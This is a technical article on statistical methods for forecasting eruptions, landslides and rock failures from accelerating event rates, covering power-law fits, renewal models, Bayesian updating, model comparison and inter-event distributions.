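# Forecasting when an accelerating sequence of events will end: renewal models, inter-event distributions and Bayesian updating

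## What a failure-date forecast assumes

Failure forecasting means trying to estimate when a large, sudden event will happen from the acceleration of smaller events before it. The large event may be an eruption, a landslide or the rupture of a rock sample in a press, and the smaller ones are earthquakes, slips or cracks. The volcano Tungurahua, in Ecuador, exploded on 14 July 2013 after little more than a day of small earthquakes. *Volcanic eruption forecasts from accelerating rates of drumbeat long-period earthquakes* (Bell, Naylor and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average gap between these earthquakes shrank over that day from more than ten minutes to less than ten seconds. Anyone watching would have guessed that something was coming, but estimating the date and an honest margin of error is harder.

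The usual approach is to fit a curve to the event rate and forecast failure at the time when the curve becomes infinite. An event sequence is a list of event times, and the inter-event time is the time between one event and the next. The rate, λ(t), is the expected number of events per unit of time at time t. It can't be observed directly. Twelve earthquakes in an hour could easily come from an underlying rate of ten or fifteen per hour, so a forecast needs a model of the scatter as well as a curve.

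The simplest such model is the Poisson process. The chance of an event in any short interval is about the rate λ(t) times the interval's length, no matter what happened before. If the rate is constant, the inter-event times follow an exponential distribution, in which longer gaps are progressively less likely. A renewal process generalizes this constant-rate case by letting the inter-event times follow a distribution of any shape. They are still independent draws from the same distribution, so the chance of an event now depends only on the time since the last one.

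*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) explains the difference in terms of machine repair. In a renewal process, each repair leaves the machine as good as new, while in a Poisson process with a rising rate, each repair leaves it as worn as it was just before it broke. Neither model fits some volcanoes. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (Ignatieva, Bell and Worton, 2018) examines earthquakes whose rate was rising but which were too evenly spaced for a Poisson process, with another event less likely just after one had occurred. A model for them has to combine a rising rate with a dependence on the time since the last event.

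### Where the curve comes from

The standard curve goes back to landslide experiments. Fukuzono (1985), in *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*, built large model slopes of loam and sand, ran artificial rain over them until they collapsed, and measured how fast the surface crept downhill. In the last stage before collapse, the logarithm of the acceleration increased linearly with the logarithm of the velocity. In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed the same relation for eruptions, with any suitable measured signal in place of displacement. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, list ground deformation, seismicity and gas emission as candidate signals.

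Write Ω for the signal and v for its rate of change. Voight's relation is then

dv/dt = K v^β

where K and β are constants that have to come from data. (Most papers write α for β, but the gamma distribution needs that letter.) The faster the signal already moves, the faster it speeds up. In Fukuzono's experiments β usually lay between 1.5 and 2.2.

For β above 1, dividing both sides by v^β and integrating gives

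v^(1−β) = (β − 1) K (t_f − t)

The failure time t_f enters as the constant of integration. The left side is a negative power of v, so it can reach zero only if v becomes infinite, and that happens at t = t_f. Now let Ω be the running count of events, so that v is the event rate, and solve for it:

λ(t) = k (t_f − t)^(−p), with p = 1/(β − 1)

This is the power-law acceleration. The amplitude k is the rate when one unit of time remains. The exponent p sets how sharply the rate rises, because each halving of the remaining time multiplies the rate by 2^p. Fukuzono's range for β corresponds to p between 2 and about 0.8.

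When β = 2, or p = 1, 1/λ falls along a straight line that reaches zero at t_f. In its original form, the failure forecast method plots the inverse rate and extends a straight line through the points to zero to find the failure date. This works poorly on event counts. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, simulated sequences with a known failure time and found that the straight-line fit put the date too early on average. Least-squares fitting requires symmetrical scatter, which the reciprocal of a noisy count does not have. Because they attributed the error to the fitting rather than to Voight's relation, their result is a good reason to model the events themselves.

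The forecast gives a finite failure date only if β exceeds 1. At β = 1 the rate grows exponentially, and below 1 it grows more slowly; in both cases it keeps rising but never becomes infinite at a finite time. Fukuzono (1990), in *Prediction of Failure Time of a Slope by Reciprocal of Mean Velocity*, pooled his experiments with an earlier compilation of failures in soil, rock, ice and metal, 51 cases in all. He divided them into 90 stages, 74 of which followed a curve with a finite failure time. This is encouraging, but some failures needed as many as four successive curves, and a forecaster partway through such a failure cannot know how many are left.

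The exponent also decides how many events the curve implies. The expected number between times a and b is the area under λ(t), which for p other than 1 is

k [(t_f − a)^(1−p) − (t_f − b)^(1−p)] / (1 − p)

As b approaches t_f, the second term vanishes if p is below 1, so the total is finite. With p = 0.5, k = 10 and 25 hours to go, the total is 100 events, 20 of them in the last hour. If p is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

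Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, use a model in which the cumulative total stays finite at failure. They fit cumulative quantities with an exponent m, equal to 1 − p, and treat the fit as a sign of approaching failure only if m is between 0 and 1. Fits to earthquake times often give p of 1 or more. For Tungurahua, with the eruption time fixed at its true value, Bell and colleagues estimated p at about 1.05. Taken literally, that curve implies infinitely many earthquakes before t_f, so it must stop being accurate at some point before the date it is used to forecast.

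### Rescaled time

For p = 1 the expected count between a and b is

k ln((t_f − a)/(t_f − b))

If k = 20 and failure is 100 hours away, each halving of the remaining time should bring 20 ln 2, or about 14, events. That means about 14 events in the first 50 hours, about 14 in the next 25, and about 14 in the 12.5 after that.

Rescaled time, Λ(t), is the integral of λ from the start of the record up to t. It advances by one unit per expected event, so it increases by the same amount in each of those three stretches.

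An accelerating sequence cannot be a renewal process in ordinary time, because its shrinking gaps are not draws from a single distribution. In the example, one unit of rescaled time lasts 4.9 hours at the start, 29 minutes when ten hours remain and 3 minutes when one hour remains. In rescaled time the average gap is 1 throughout, and a single distribution can describe all the gaps. Lindqvist calls this a trend-renewal process, meaning that Λ transforms the event times into a renewal process. If the distribution is exponential, the result is a Poisson process with a changing rate. Other distributions make the events more regular or more clustered than a Poisson process does.

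The model therefore combines a curve λ(t), which describes the acceleration, with a distribution of rescaled gaps, which describes how regular the events are. Fixing the mean rescaled gap at 1 separates the two, because otherwise doubling both k and the mean gap would leave the process unchanged. Rescaling removes only the trend in the rate, so a single distribution is still an approximation if the gaps also become more regular as the end approaches, as Bell and colleagues found at Tungurahua.

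### From events to probabilities

Given a curve and a distribution, one can work out how probable the recorded sequence would be for any trial values of k, p and t_f. This quantity is the likelihood. For events at t₁ to t_n, observed up to the present time τ, it is the product over all events of

λ(t_i) f(Λ(t_i) − Λ(t_(i−1)))

multiplied by the probability that a gap lasts at least Λ(τ) − Λ(t_n). Here f is the probability density of the rescaled gaps. The final factor is easy to forget, and it matters in a live forecast: a silence since the last event is evidence too.

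Bayesian updating combines the likelihood with a prior, the probability distribution of the unknowns before the data are considered, to give a posterior, the distribution afterwards. Suppose that p = 1 and k = 20 are known, that events follow the Poisson model, and that the failure time is 20, 40 or 80 hours after the start, with equal prior probability. Six events arrive in the first ten hours. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of exactly six events for that failure time, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior probabilities in the last column.

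| Failure time | Prior | Expected events in 10 hours | Probability of exactly 6 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 33% | 13.9 | 0.009 | 5% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 5.8 | 0.160 | 78% |
| 80 hours | 33% | 2.7 | 0.035 | 17% |

A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. In this toy case, the range from 40 to 80 hours contains about 95%. A real analysis treats t_f as continuous, leaves k and p unknown as well, and uses the time of every event instead of one count. The calculation is then too hard to do by hand, so Ignatieva and colleagues used a computer to draw many thousands of samples from the posterior.

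The table has no row for the possibility that the earthquakes die away and nothing happens. The model gives that outcome zero probability, however many events are observed. A credible interval for t_f describes the uncertainty among the dates that the model allows and does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

### Three kinds of test

A retrospective fit measures how well a model describes events already on record. The analyst may use the whole sequence and may even fix the failure time, t_f, at its known date. This kind of fit is the weakest test of a forecast, because a model can fit past events closely and still predict the wrong failure date.

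In a pseudo-prospective forecast, the analyst knows the outcome but gives the model only the data available at some earlier time, then moves that time forward and repeats the fit. Ignatieva and colleagues did this in 50 steps. Some papers call the same exercise a "retrospective forecast". Hindsight still influences the test, mostly through the choice of sequence, because people replay the ones that accelerated and ended in an eruption. It can also influence which data are used. In a separate retrospective fit, Ignatieva and colleagues left out the last 200 minutes before the explosion, when the earthquakes had begun to merge. An observatory might have spotted the merging as it happened, but it could not have counted back 200 minutes from an eruption that had not yet occurred.

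A prospective forecast is recorded before the outcome is known. Lei and colleagues are running an experiment with such forecasts at Axial Seamount, a submarine volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon that last erupted in 2015. Since November 2025 they have written a forecast roughly once a month, kept the text secret and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. They had sealed twelve forecasts by November 2026 and will open them all after the next eruption, including any that failed. Until then, the experiment cannot show how accurate the method is. The underlying model had previously been tested on volcanoes only retrospectively.

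One successful forecast is little evidence that a method is reliable. Researchers used the pattern of Axial's inflation to forecast its 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, to within a one-year window. The same technique has not given reliable forecasts since, because the rate of inflation varied.

### Three assumptions behind the date

Every date from a power-law fit rests on three assumptions, and each can fail separately.

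A failure-date forecast assumes that the curve holds from the last data point until failure. Voight (1989), in *A Relation to Describe Rate-Dependent Material Failure*, presented the relation for metals, ice, concrete, rock and soil in the terminal stages of failure, at roughly constant stress and temperature. Experimenters can maintain these conditions in a laboratory, but under a volcano, moving magma can change the stress quickly, and the event rate may change with it.

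The forecast also assumes that the large event comes at t_f, when the modelled rate becomes infinite. No real rate can do that. If the system gives way once the rate reaches some limit λ*, failure comes earlier than t_f by (k/λ*)^(1/p). With p = 1 and a limit of 400 events an hour, that is 3 minutes for k = 20 but 45 minutes for k = 300. Fukuzono reports that Voight warned about this error because it makes the forecast late, which is more dangerous than early. Fukuzono was less worried. In some of his experiments the slope's acceleration eased just before the end, and the collapse came slightly after the projected time. In one run of about 40 minutes, the curve was wrong only for about the last 15 seconds. At Tungurahua the error was in the direction Voight warned about. The explosion came about an hour before the mean estimate of t_f, though within its stated uncertainty.

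Finally, the forecast assumes that the record is complete. This is least likely near the end, when each earthquake starts before the shaking from the last one has died down. Missing events flatten the curve and push the fitted date later. The number missed also depends on how the catalogue is compiled. Bell and colleagues picked 960 earthquakes by hand from the final 24 hours at Tungurahua, and the observatory's catalogue held 427 of them.

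## Deciding whether events are accelerating, and along what curve

Anyone who lists event times must choose what counts as an event and when to start the list. Either choice can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

### What to count, and from when

The number of small earthquakes a network detects depends on its instruments as well as on the volcano. At Axial Seamount, software registers an earthquake only when at least eight channels across four stations pick it up within 1.5 seconds, and it filters out the calls of fin whales. The catalogue goes down to magnitude −1.7, but Lei and colleagues estimate that it is complete only above magnitude 0.05, and they drop everything smaller. Without such a cutoff, a new sensor or a quieter sea could raise the earthquake count even if the volcano were no more active.

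They then weight each remaining earthquake by the square root of its energy. The largest, of magnitude 3.4, gets about 325 times the weight of one at the cutoff. A weighted total may track the damage better than a plain count, but it can't be used in a renewal model, which needs a list of events that all count the same.

The definition of an event also affects how regular the sequence looks. If a catalogue lists only every fourth event of a Poisson process, each gap is the sum of four exponential waits, and long and short waits partly cancel. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, falls from 1 to 0.5, so random activity looks fairly regular.

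The start of the sequence is harder to determine. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, reanalysed more than five years of rising seismicity before the 1983 eruption of Kilauea, in Hawaii. Those years included many smaller eruptions and underground intrusions of magma, often with their own short accelerations, so an analyst could reasonably see either one acceleration lasting years or a series of accelerations lasting months.

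Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Universal scaling between precursory duration and event size across mechanically driven geohazards*, choose the start by calculation instead of by eye. They fit a seven-parameter curve from every start date s that leaves at least 30 data points, and keep the date with the lowest value of

r²/(n − 7) − c s

Here r² is the sum of the squared misfits, n is the number of data points after s, and c is the slope of a line through the misfits plotted against s. Shorter windows are easier to fit, so the misfit tends to fall as s moves later. This makes c negative, so the last term penalizes late starts. For the Veslemannen landslide in Norway, which collapsed on 5 September 2019, the method puts the start 109 days before the collapse. For Axial's 2011 eruption, it puts the start 8.7 years before the eruption.

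In the open review of *Universal scaling*, the referee Stefan Hergarten wrote that the calculated start made sense to him for the landslide and for a rockburst in a mine, but not for a glacier or for Axial. An anonymous referee objected that the date is objective only for someone who has already accepted the curve, and asked for a check against an independent definition. Lei and Sornette declined in their *Response to Referee #2* (2026), arguing that another definition would measure something else. They added that their estimates stabilize as more of the record becomes available.

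That may be a fair answer to a question about physics, but for a forecaster it means that if either the start date or the curve is wrong, so is the other. The estimates also settle late. At Veslemannen they settled around August 2019, within weeks of the collapse. An easier safeguard, which Bell, Greenhough and colleagues recommend, is to repeat the analysis with different selections of the data and see whether the answer changes.

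### Is the rate rising at all?

The Laplace test compares the average event time with the midpoint of the record. If events follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, their times scatter evenly over the record, so the average should be close to the midpoint. For n events in a record of length T, the standard deviation of this average is T/√(12n). Twenty events in ten days should average day 5, give or take 0.65 days, and an average later than day 6.1 would happen by chance only one time in twenty.

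The test assumes Poisson scatter. If the events are clustered, with a CV of 2, the standard deviation roughly doubles, and chance alone puts the average past day 6.1 about one time in five. If the events are more regular than Poisson, the standard deviation is smaller, so a rise that fails the test may still be real. Dividing the result by the CV approximately corrects for both clustering and regularity.

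The test also takes the start of the record as given. If an analyst looks back over a year and starts the record at the quietest moment, that choice biases the test towards finding an acceleration.

### Why a straight line through inverse rates fails

The original failure forecast method gives biased dates even when p = 1 and the inverse rate therefore falls along a straight line. The bias arises because taking the inverse changes the scatter.

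For a Poisson count with mean μ, the average of the inverse count (excluding zeros, which have no inverse) is higher than 1/μ by a fraction of roughly 1/μ. The inverse count is therefore about 10% too high on average in an early interval with an expected count of 10, but only 1% too high in a late one with an expected count of 100. This lifts the early end of the line more than the late end, so the line is too steep and reaches zero too soon. With those two points, it reaches zero about 91% of the way from the late point to the true end time. The early points also scatter far more widely than the late ones, yet ordinary least squares gives them equal weight.

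In 2011, Bell and colleagues evaluated the method by measuring its error on simulated earthquake and strain sequences in which failure came on day 1000 and p was 0.8. They made forecasts for 1,000 sequences on days 750, 850 and 950. The dates from the straight-line fit varied widely and were too early on average on all three days. In a separate run of 200 strain sequences, the fit gave too early a date for every sequence throughout the last third of the record. The error shrank with more data but did not disappear.

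Their replacement is a generalized linear model, a form of regression that leaves the counts as they are. It describes the expected rate as

λ(t) = (a + b t)^(−p)

and finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable under a Poisson distribution. For strain it uses a Gaussian distribution instead. The forecast date is −a/b, where the expression in brackets reaches zero. On the same simulations the average error was close to zero and the spread was much smaller. It remained wider for earthquakes than for strain, because a few dozen random events carry less information than a thousand daily measurements.

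The new method also did better on real data. Bell and colleagues applied both methods to two experiments in which sandstone crept slowly to failure, and to the earthquakes before the September 1989 eruption of Etna, in Sicily. At Etna both methods gave dates that were too early. The straight-line method often gave an eruption date earlier than the day of the forecast, an error that is easy to notice. The comparisons relied partly on hindsight, because the values of p came from fits to complete sequences. A forecaster who doesn't know p would have to try many values, which would widen the range of dates.

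### Constant, exponential or power law

The generalized linear model assumes that the curve is a power law. To check this, an analyst can fit several curves to the event times by maximum likelihood and compare them. A curve with more free parameters will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so the comparison needs a penalty. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion,

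BIC = −2 ln L + P ln n

where L is the likelihood at the best fit, P is the number of free parameters and n is the number of events. The lower value wins. Each additional parameter has to raise ln L by at least (ln n)/2 to pay for itself.

A constant rate has one parameter, an exponential rise has two, and a power law has three if t_f is unknown. The example from the previous section, with p = 1, k = 20 and failure after 100 hours, shows how long a constant rate can remain the preferred model when the true rate follows a power law. The fourth column below gives the average advantage in ln L of the true power law over the best constant rate. The last column gives the advantage needed to justify two more parameters.

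| Hours elapsed | Hours left | Expected events | Average gain in ln L | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 25 | 28 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 46 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

Halfway to failure, the data show almost no sign of acceleration. After 75 hours, deciding whether events are accelerating is still close to chance, since a fitted curve gains about 1 more in fit by following the noise. The acceleration becomes clear only in the last quarter of the time to failure.

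Telling a power law from an exponential is harder still, because both rise. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues simulated 500 sequences of each kind and fitted both curves. The true curve had the lower BIC 70% of the time with 20 events per sequence, 90% with 100 and 99% with 1,000, where guessing would give 50%. These rates are optimistic for a live forecast, because the fits used the true failure time.

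On real sequences the results were mixed:

| Sequence | Better curve | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandstone creep experiment | Power law, p = 0.9 | Only the power law matches the final rise |
| Etna, before the 1989 eruption | Power law, p = 0.6 | BIC lower by 21 |
| Kilauea, before the August 1981 intrusion | Exponential | BIC lower by 11 |
| Kilauea, before the June 1982 intrusion | Exponential | BIC lower by 14 |
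| Mauna Loa, before the 1984 eruption | Exponential | The power law misses in a systematic pattern |
| Kilauea, before the 1983 eruption | Neither | Too many days outside the 95% range of both |

When two curves have the same number of parameters, a BIC difference of d means that the data are e^(d/2) times as probable under the better one. At Etna this ratio is more than ten thousand. The last row is a warning that one curve will always have the better BIC, even when both fit badly.

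Bell, Greenhough and colleagues argue against concluding that Hawaiian volcanoes accelerate exponentially, which would leave them without a finite t_f. They took a simulated power-law sequence, cut it off 20 days before its singularity and refitted both curves as if the eruption had happened at the cut. The estimate of p fell from 0.71 to 0.22, and the exponential fit slightly better even though a power law had generated the events. The curves differ mostly in the final stretch before the singularity, which never occurs if the volcano erupts first.

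A live forecast is made before the final stretch of data exists, so the forecaster can't tell from the early data whether the curve has a failure date. A forecaster who uses the power law is therefore relying on a prior belief about how such systems fail. Earthquakes that trigger other earthquakes make the choice of curve even less certain, because the likelihoods are based on Poisson scatter. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues expect both the choice of curve and the predicted date to be reliable only a short time in advance.

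### Adding oscillations to the curve

Real failures often stop and start. *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of prediction to this pattern, in which bursts of activity alternate with ever shorter pauses. The remedy proposed there is the log-periodic power law. For a cumulative signal Ω, such as displacement or an earthquake count, it is

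Ω(t) = A + {B + C cos[ω ln(t_f − t) − φ]} (t_f − t)^m

If C is zero, this is an ordinary power law with m = 1 − p. The cosine adds an oscillation in the logarithm of the remaining time, so each cycle is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω). With ω near 9, the factor is about 2, and peaks might come 64, 32, 16 and 8 days before failure. If the oscillation is real, it helps in estimating the failure date, because the cycles shrink towards the same date as the overall acceleration.

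*LPPLS*, a short account by the researchers themselves, reports a test of the log-periodic curve against the plain power law on 109 failures from the last hundred years (49 landslides, 32 eruptions, 17 glacier breakoffs and 11 rockbursts). The log-periodic curve described the failures significantly better across a range of measures.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the plain power law is a special case of the log-periodic one, so the larger model always fits the same data at least as well. Its three additional parameters, C, ω and φ, are also unusually good at fitting noise. Even if no oscillation exists, the fitting procedure searches a range of frequencies and keeps the one that best matches the noise. Penalizing extra parameters helps, but the usual penalties don't account for that search. The test also can't show how the curve behaves on a sequence that stalled, because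 all 109 sequences ended in failure.

Cumulative event data make the problem worse. A chance surplus of events in one week stays in every later total, so the total drifts smoothly above and below its trend, which can look like an oscillation. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues list regression on cumulative data among the methods that give invalid statistics. The Axial experiment fits the log-periodic curve to a cumulative total, and one of its three ways of estimating uncertainty reshuffles the differences between the data and the curve as though they were independent. For the earthquake data, this reshuffling probably makes the range of dates too narrow.

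A better test is to make forecasts using only the data available before the event. *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, May 2026) applies this pseudo-prospective test to three landslides. At Preonzo, in Switzerland, the forecast dates fluctuated for weeks and became sharply concentrated on the right date only on the last day. At Veslemannen, they clustered near the true date in the final weeks.

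The Stampa rock slope in Norway is the most instructive of the three because it shows that a narrow distribution of predicted dates is not a sign of accuracy. A few days before the slope's first collapse, on 1 July 2023, some forecasts gave a narrow range of dates just after the time of the forecast, and the predicted date kept moving later as time passed. The forecasts began to cluster around the true date on 30 June, less than a day before the collapse.

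Lei and Sornette write that close to failure, tiny disturbances, even rounding errors, can greatly change the fitted parameters, and their warning scheme never raises the alert level on the log-periodic forecast alone. A referee of *A robust multi-indicator framework* noticed that some of the predicted failure times lay in the past, and asked whether the forecast had little influence on the warnings because it "didn't work well as a predictor". The evidence from these three slopes suggests that the oscillations add some information in the last days or hours before failure, but it doesn't yet justify trusting a date forecast earlier than that. The replay did not include a plain power law for comparison.

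### A fixed date or a random one

All the curves so far are fixed-date models, meaning that they treat t_f as fixed but unknown. The rate rises because t_f is getting closer, and one more earthquake today doesn't change tomorrow's rate.

In a random-date model, each event raises the rate of the next one. The end date is not fixed in advance, and a chance run of early events brings it forward. People often confuse this model with one that has a fixed end date because their curves can look the same.

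*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solves a random-date model exactly. It applies the model to AI research, where each software improvement might speed up the search for the next. The paper presents its numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts of AI development. The same mathematics applies to any events with this kind of feedback.

Let the first event arrive at rate λ₀, and let every event multiply the rate by e^ℓ, so that ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the rate per event. Between events the rate stays constant, and each wait is exponential. The expected waits are

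1/λ₀, e^(−ℓ)/λ₀, e^(−2ℓ)/λ₀, …

This is a shrinking geometric series that sums to 1/[λ₀(1 − e^(−ℓ))]. Infinitely many events therefore fit into a finite time, and the rate becomes infinite at the end of it.

If ℓ is small, each event raises the rate λ by about ℓλ. Since λ events arrive per unit of time, the rate grows at about ℓλ². This is Voight's relation with β = 2, which leads to the power law with p = 1 and k = 1/ℓ. The example with k = 20 and 100 hours to go corresponds to ℓ = 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.2 events per hour. Because the two models give nearly the same curve, a good fit to it is not evidence for either model over the other.

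The fixed-date and random-date models differ in how precisely an analyst who knew every parameter exactly could forecast the end. In the fixed-date model, t_f is one of the parameters, so there is nothing left to forecast. In the random-date model with ℓ = 0.05, the expected time to the end is 103 hours, with a standard deviation of 16 hours. Once the rate has grown tenfold, these figures fall to about 10 hours and 1.6 hours, so the standard deviation is still 16% of the expected time remaining.

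The reason is that the process restarts at every event as a faster copy of itself. After n events all future rates are e^(nℓ) times what they were at the beginning, so all future waits are shorter by the same factor and their proportions are unchanged. Exponential waits have no memory, which extends the result to any moment between events. Li and colleagues call this residual-time self-similarity. It gives a relative standard deviation of

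√[(1 − e^(−ℓ))/(1 + e^(−ℓ))]

at every stage, or about √(ℓ/2) for small ℓ. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the next few gaps always make up the same share of the time left. In one of their illustrations ℓ is 0.27, so each event raises the rate by 31%. The expected time remaining is then always 4.2 times the current expected gap, and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that gap.

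In practice the two models differ less than this, because t_f is unknown in the fixed-date model too. If it has to be estimated from the events alone, with Poisson scatter, p = 1 and k known, its standard error can't fall much below √(2/k) times the remaining time. For k = 20 that is 32% of the remaining time, however close the end is. Measurements of ground deformation or gas could reduce this uncertainty, because the date is already fixed. No measurement could do so in the random-date model, where the date depends on waits that haven't happened yet. Unknown parameters add to the uncertainty in both models, and in the random-date model doubt about whether the feedback is strong enough can even make the mean waiting time infinite.

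In the random-date model, each event multiplies the rate by the same factor, so the average rate, measured backwards from the end, oscillates in the logarithm of the remaining time, as the log-periodic curve does. Li and colleagues calculate that the oscillation is only about 0.3% of the average rate when each event more than triples the rate, and 11% when each event multiplies it by ten. The pauses and bursts that Lei and Sornette fit would therefore need a cause other than feedback from many small events.

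### How many events reveal the feedback

Li and colleagues also ask how many events an observer needs to tell this kind of acceleration from a constant rate. Under acceleration, the logarithm of the rate rises by jℓ after j events. The evidence from each gap grows with the square of that rise, so the total evidence from n gaps grows as ℓ²n³.

More exactly, take the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. For small ℓ it is roughly normal, with a variance of ℓ²n³/3. Its mean is +ℓ²n³/6 if the rate is accelerating and −ℓ²n³/6 if the rate is constant. An observer who decides by its sign is working √(ℓ²n³/12) standard deviations from either mean. Setting this equal to z, the normal quantile for the error rate that the observer will accept, gives

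n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

For a 5% chance of error in each direction, z is 1.645 and the formula becomes n ≈ 3.19 ℓ^(−2/3), which gives about 15 events when ℓ = 0.1. Because of the exponent, detecting feedback one-eighth as strong takes only four times as many events.

Li and colleagues also computed the exact numbers, which are one or two events higher. The last column shows the average time remaining at the decision, as a share of the average total.

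| ℓ | Rise in rate per event | Events by the formula | Exact number | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 0.4% | 129 | 130 | 60% |
| 0.037 | 4% | 29 | 30 | 33% |
| 0.27 | 31% | 8 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 145% | 3 | 5 | 1% |

Strong feedback takes fewer events to detect but leaves much less time to act. For the example with ℓ = 0.05, the formula gives about 24 events, by which point roughly 70% of the expected time has passed. The BIC comparison, which assumed a fixed date and unknown parameters, gave a similar answer.

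Li and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the observer, who knows the starting rate and the exact value of ℓ, sees every event, and knows that any acceleration began with the first one. If the starting rate is unknown, their calculation suggests that the observer needs about 1.59 times as many events, or 23 to 24 for ℓ = 0.1, though they have not proved this. If ℓ is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of events is enough, because a very weak acceleration looks just like a constant rate. The observer must then choose in advance the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

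The formula's threshold is also meant for a single test, run after a number of events chosen beforehand. An observatory that repeats the test after every earthquake has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold.

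## Choosing a distribution for the times between events

Rescaling time turns an accelerating sequence into one whose gaps average 1. A forecaster still has to choose a distribution for those gaps, and the choice affects how much a close pair of events or a long period without events should change the forecast.

### Five distributions with the same average

Let x be a gap in rescaled time. The densities below all have a mean of 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers n.

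| Distribution | Density | CV |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 1 |
| Gamma, shape α | α^α x^(α−1) e^(−αx) / Γ(α) | 1/√α |
| Weibull, shape w | w g^w x^(w−1) e^(−(gx)^w), where g = Γ(1 + 1/w) | √[Γ(1 + 2/w)/g² − 1] |
| Inverse Gaussian | e^(−(x−1)²/(2c²x)) / √(2πc²x³) | c |
| Lognormal | e^(−(ln x + σ²/2)²/(2σ²)) / (xσ√(2π)) | √(e^(σ²) − 1) |

The gamma distribution becomes the exponential when α = 1, and the Weibull does when w = 1. The inverse Gaussian is never exponential, even when its CV is 1.

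The distributions are easiest to compare by their hazard, the chance of an event now given the time since the last one. The hazard equals the density at x divided by the probability that a gap lasts longer than x. Multiplying it by λ(t) converts it to events per hour. In the next table, every distribution except the exponential has a CV of 0.5, which makes α = 4, w about 2.1 and σ about 0.47.

| Distribution | Chance of a gap under 0.25 | Hazard at x = 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Eventually | Chance of a gap over 3 |
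|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 22% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Gamma | 1.9% | 0.84 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 3.09 | 4 | 0.23% |
| Weibull | 4.1% | 0.76 | 1.63 | 3.49 | 5.46 | No limit | 0.04% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.2% | 0.93 | 1.97 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2 | 0.47% |
| Lognormal | 0.3% | 0.89 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.03 | 0 | 0.52% |

Up to about the average gap, the four regular distributions are hard to tell apart. After that, the gamma hazard keeps rising towards α and the Weibull hazard rises without limit. The inverse Gaussian hazard peaks and then falls towards 1/(2c²), which is half the gamma limit at the same CV because α = 1/c². A silence of three average gaps is therefore twice as likely under the inverse Gaussian as under the gamma, and a silence of four is five times as likely. In a live forecast, the same silence is stronger evidence against a high rate under the gamma model, so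 the choice between the two models can change the forecast date.

### The mechanism behind each shape

The exponential distribution describes the times between independent events, such as cracks opening in many places that don't affect one another. Knowing when one event happened then doesn't help predict when the next will.

A gamma distribution with a whole-number α arises when each event follows α hidden stages, each with an exponential wait of the same average length. For example, if a catalogue lists every fourth event of a Poisson process, the times between listed events follow a gamma distribution with α = 4. After a long silence, probably only the last stage remains, and it ends at rate α, so the hazard rate approaches α. A fractional α can't be a number of stages, so a gamma fit on its own is weak evidence for hidden stages.

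The Weibull distribution is the standard model of wear. Dzierma and Wehrmann (2010), in *Eruption time series statistically examined*, associate it with failure by one dominant process, such as gas pressure building up in maturing magma. *Stochastic Stick-Slip Model Linking Crustal Shear Strength and Earthquake Interevent Times* (2012) derives it from the strength of faults. If the load on a fault rises steadily from zero, the time to failure is proportional to the fault's strength, so when strengths follow a Weibull distribution, the times do too.

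The inverse Gaussian has the most explicit mechanism. *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* (Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg, 2002) describes a fault whose load rises at a steady rate r while random disturbances push it up and down. When the load reaches a threshold Y, an earthquake occurs and the load drops back to its starting level. The gaps between earthquakes then follow an inverse Gaussian distribution, which seismologists call the Brownian passage time distribution. If δ is the size of the disturbances, the mean gap is Y/r and the CV is δ/√(rY).

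An event cannot immediately follow another, because the load must first climb back to the threshold. After a long time without an event, the load has probably drifted downwards and its likely distance from the threshold stops changing, so the hazard levels off. It levels off above its long-run average if the CV is below 0.707, and below that average if the CV is higher.

In *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999) raise the objection to their own model that strain on real faults builds up much more smoothly than a random walk. They answer that the load in the model is a formal quantity that also represents changes in the fault's strength, fluid pressure and stress left by the last earthquake. This makes the model more flexible but its mechanism harder to test.

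If the load starts rising four times as fast while the disturbances stay the same, the mean gap falls to a quarter and, by the formula for the CV, the CV halves. But using a single distribution in rescaled time assumes that the CV stays constant, which requires the disturbances to speed up along with the load. The earthquakes at Tungurahua became more regular as the explosion approached, a change in the direction expected if the disturbances stayed constant.

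*Temporal fluctuation scaling in nonstationary counting processes* (2013) presents a more flexible model, in which the variance of the gaps can follow any power of the rate. That power is an extra parameter that must be estimated from the event times, which is hard to do accurately when there are few events.

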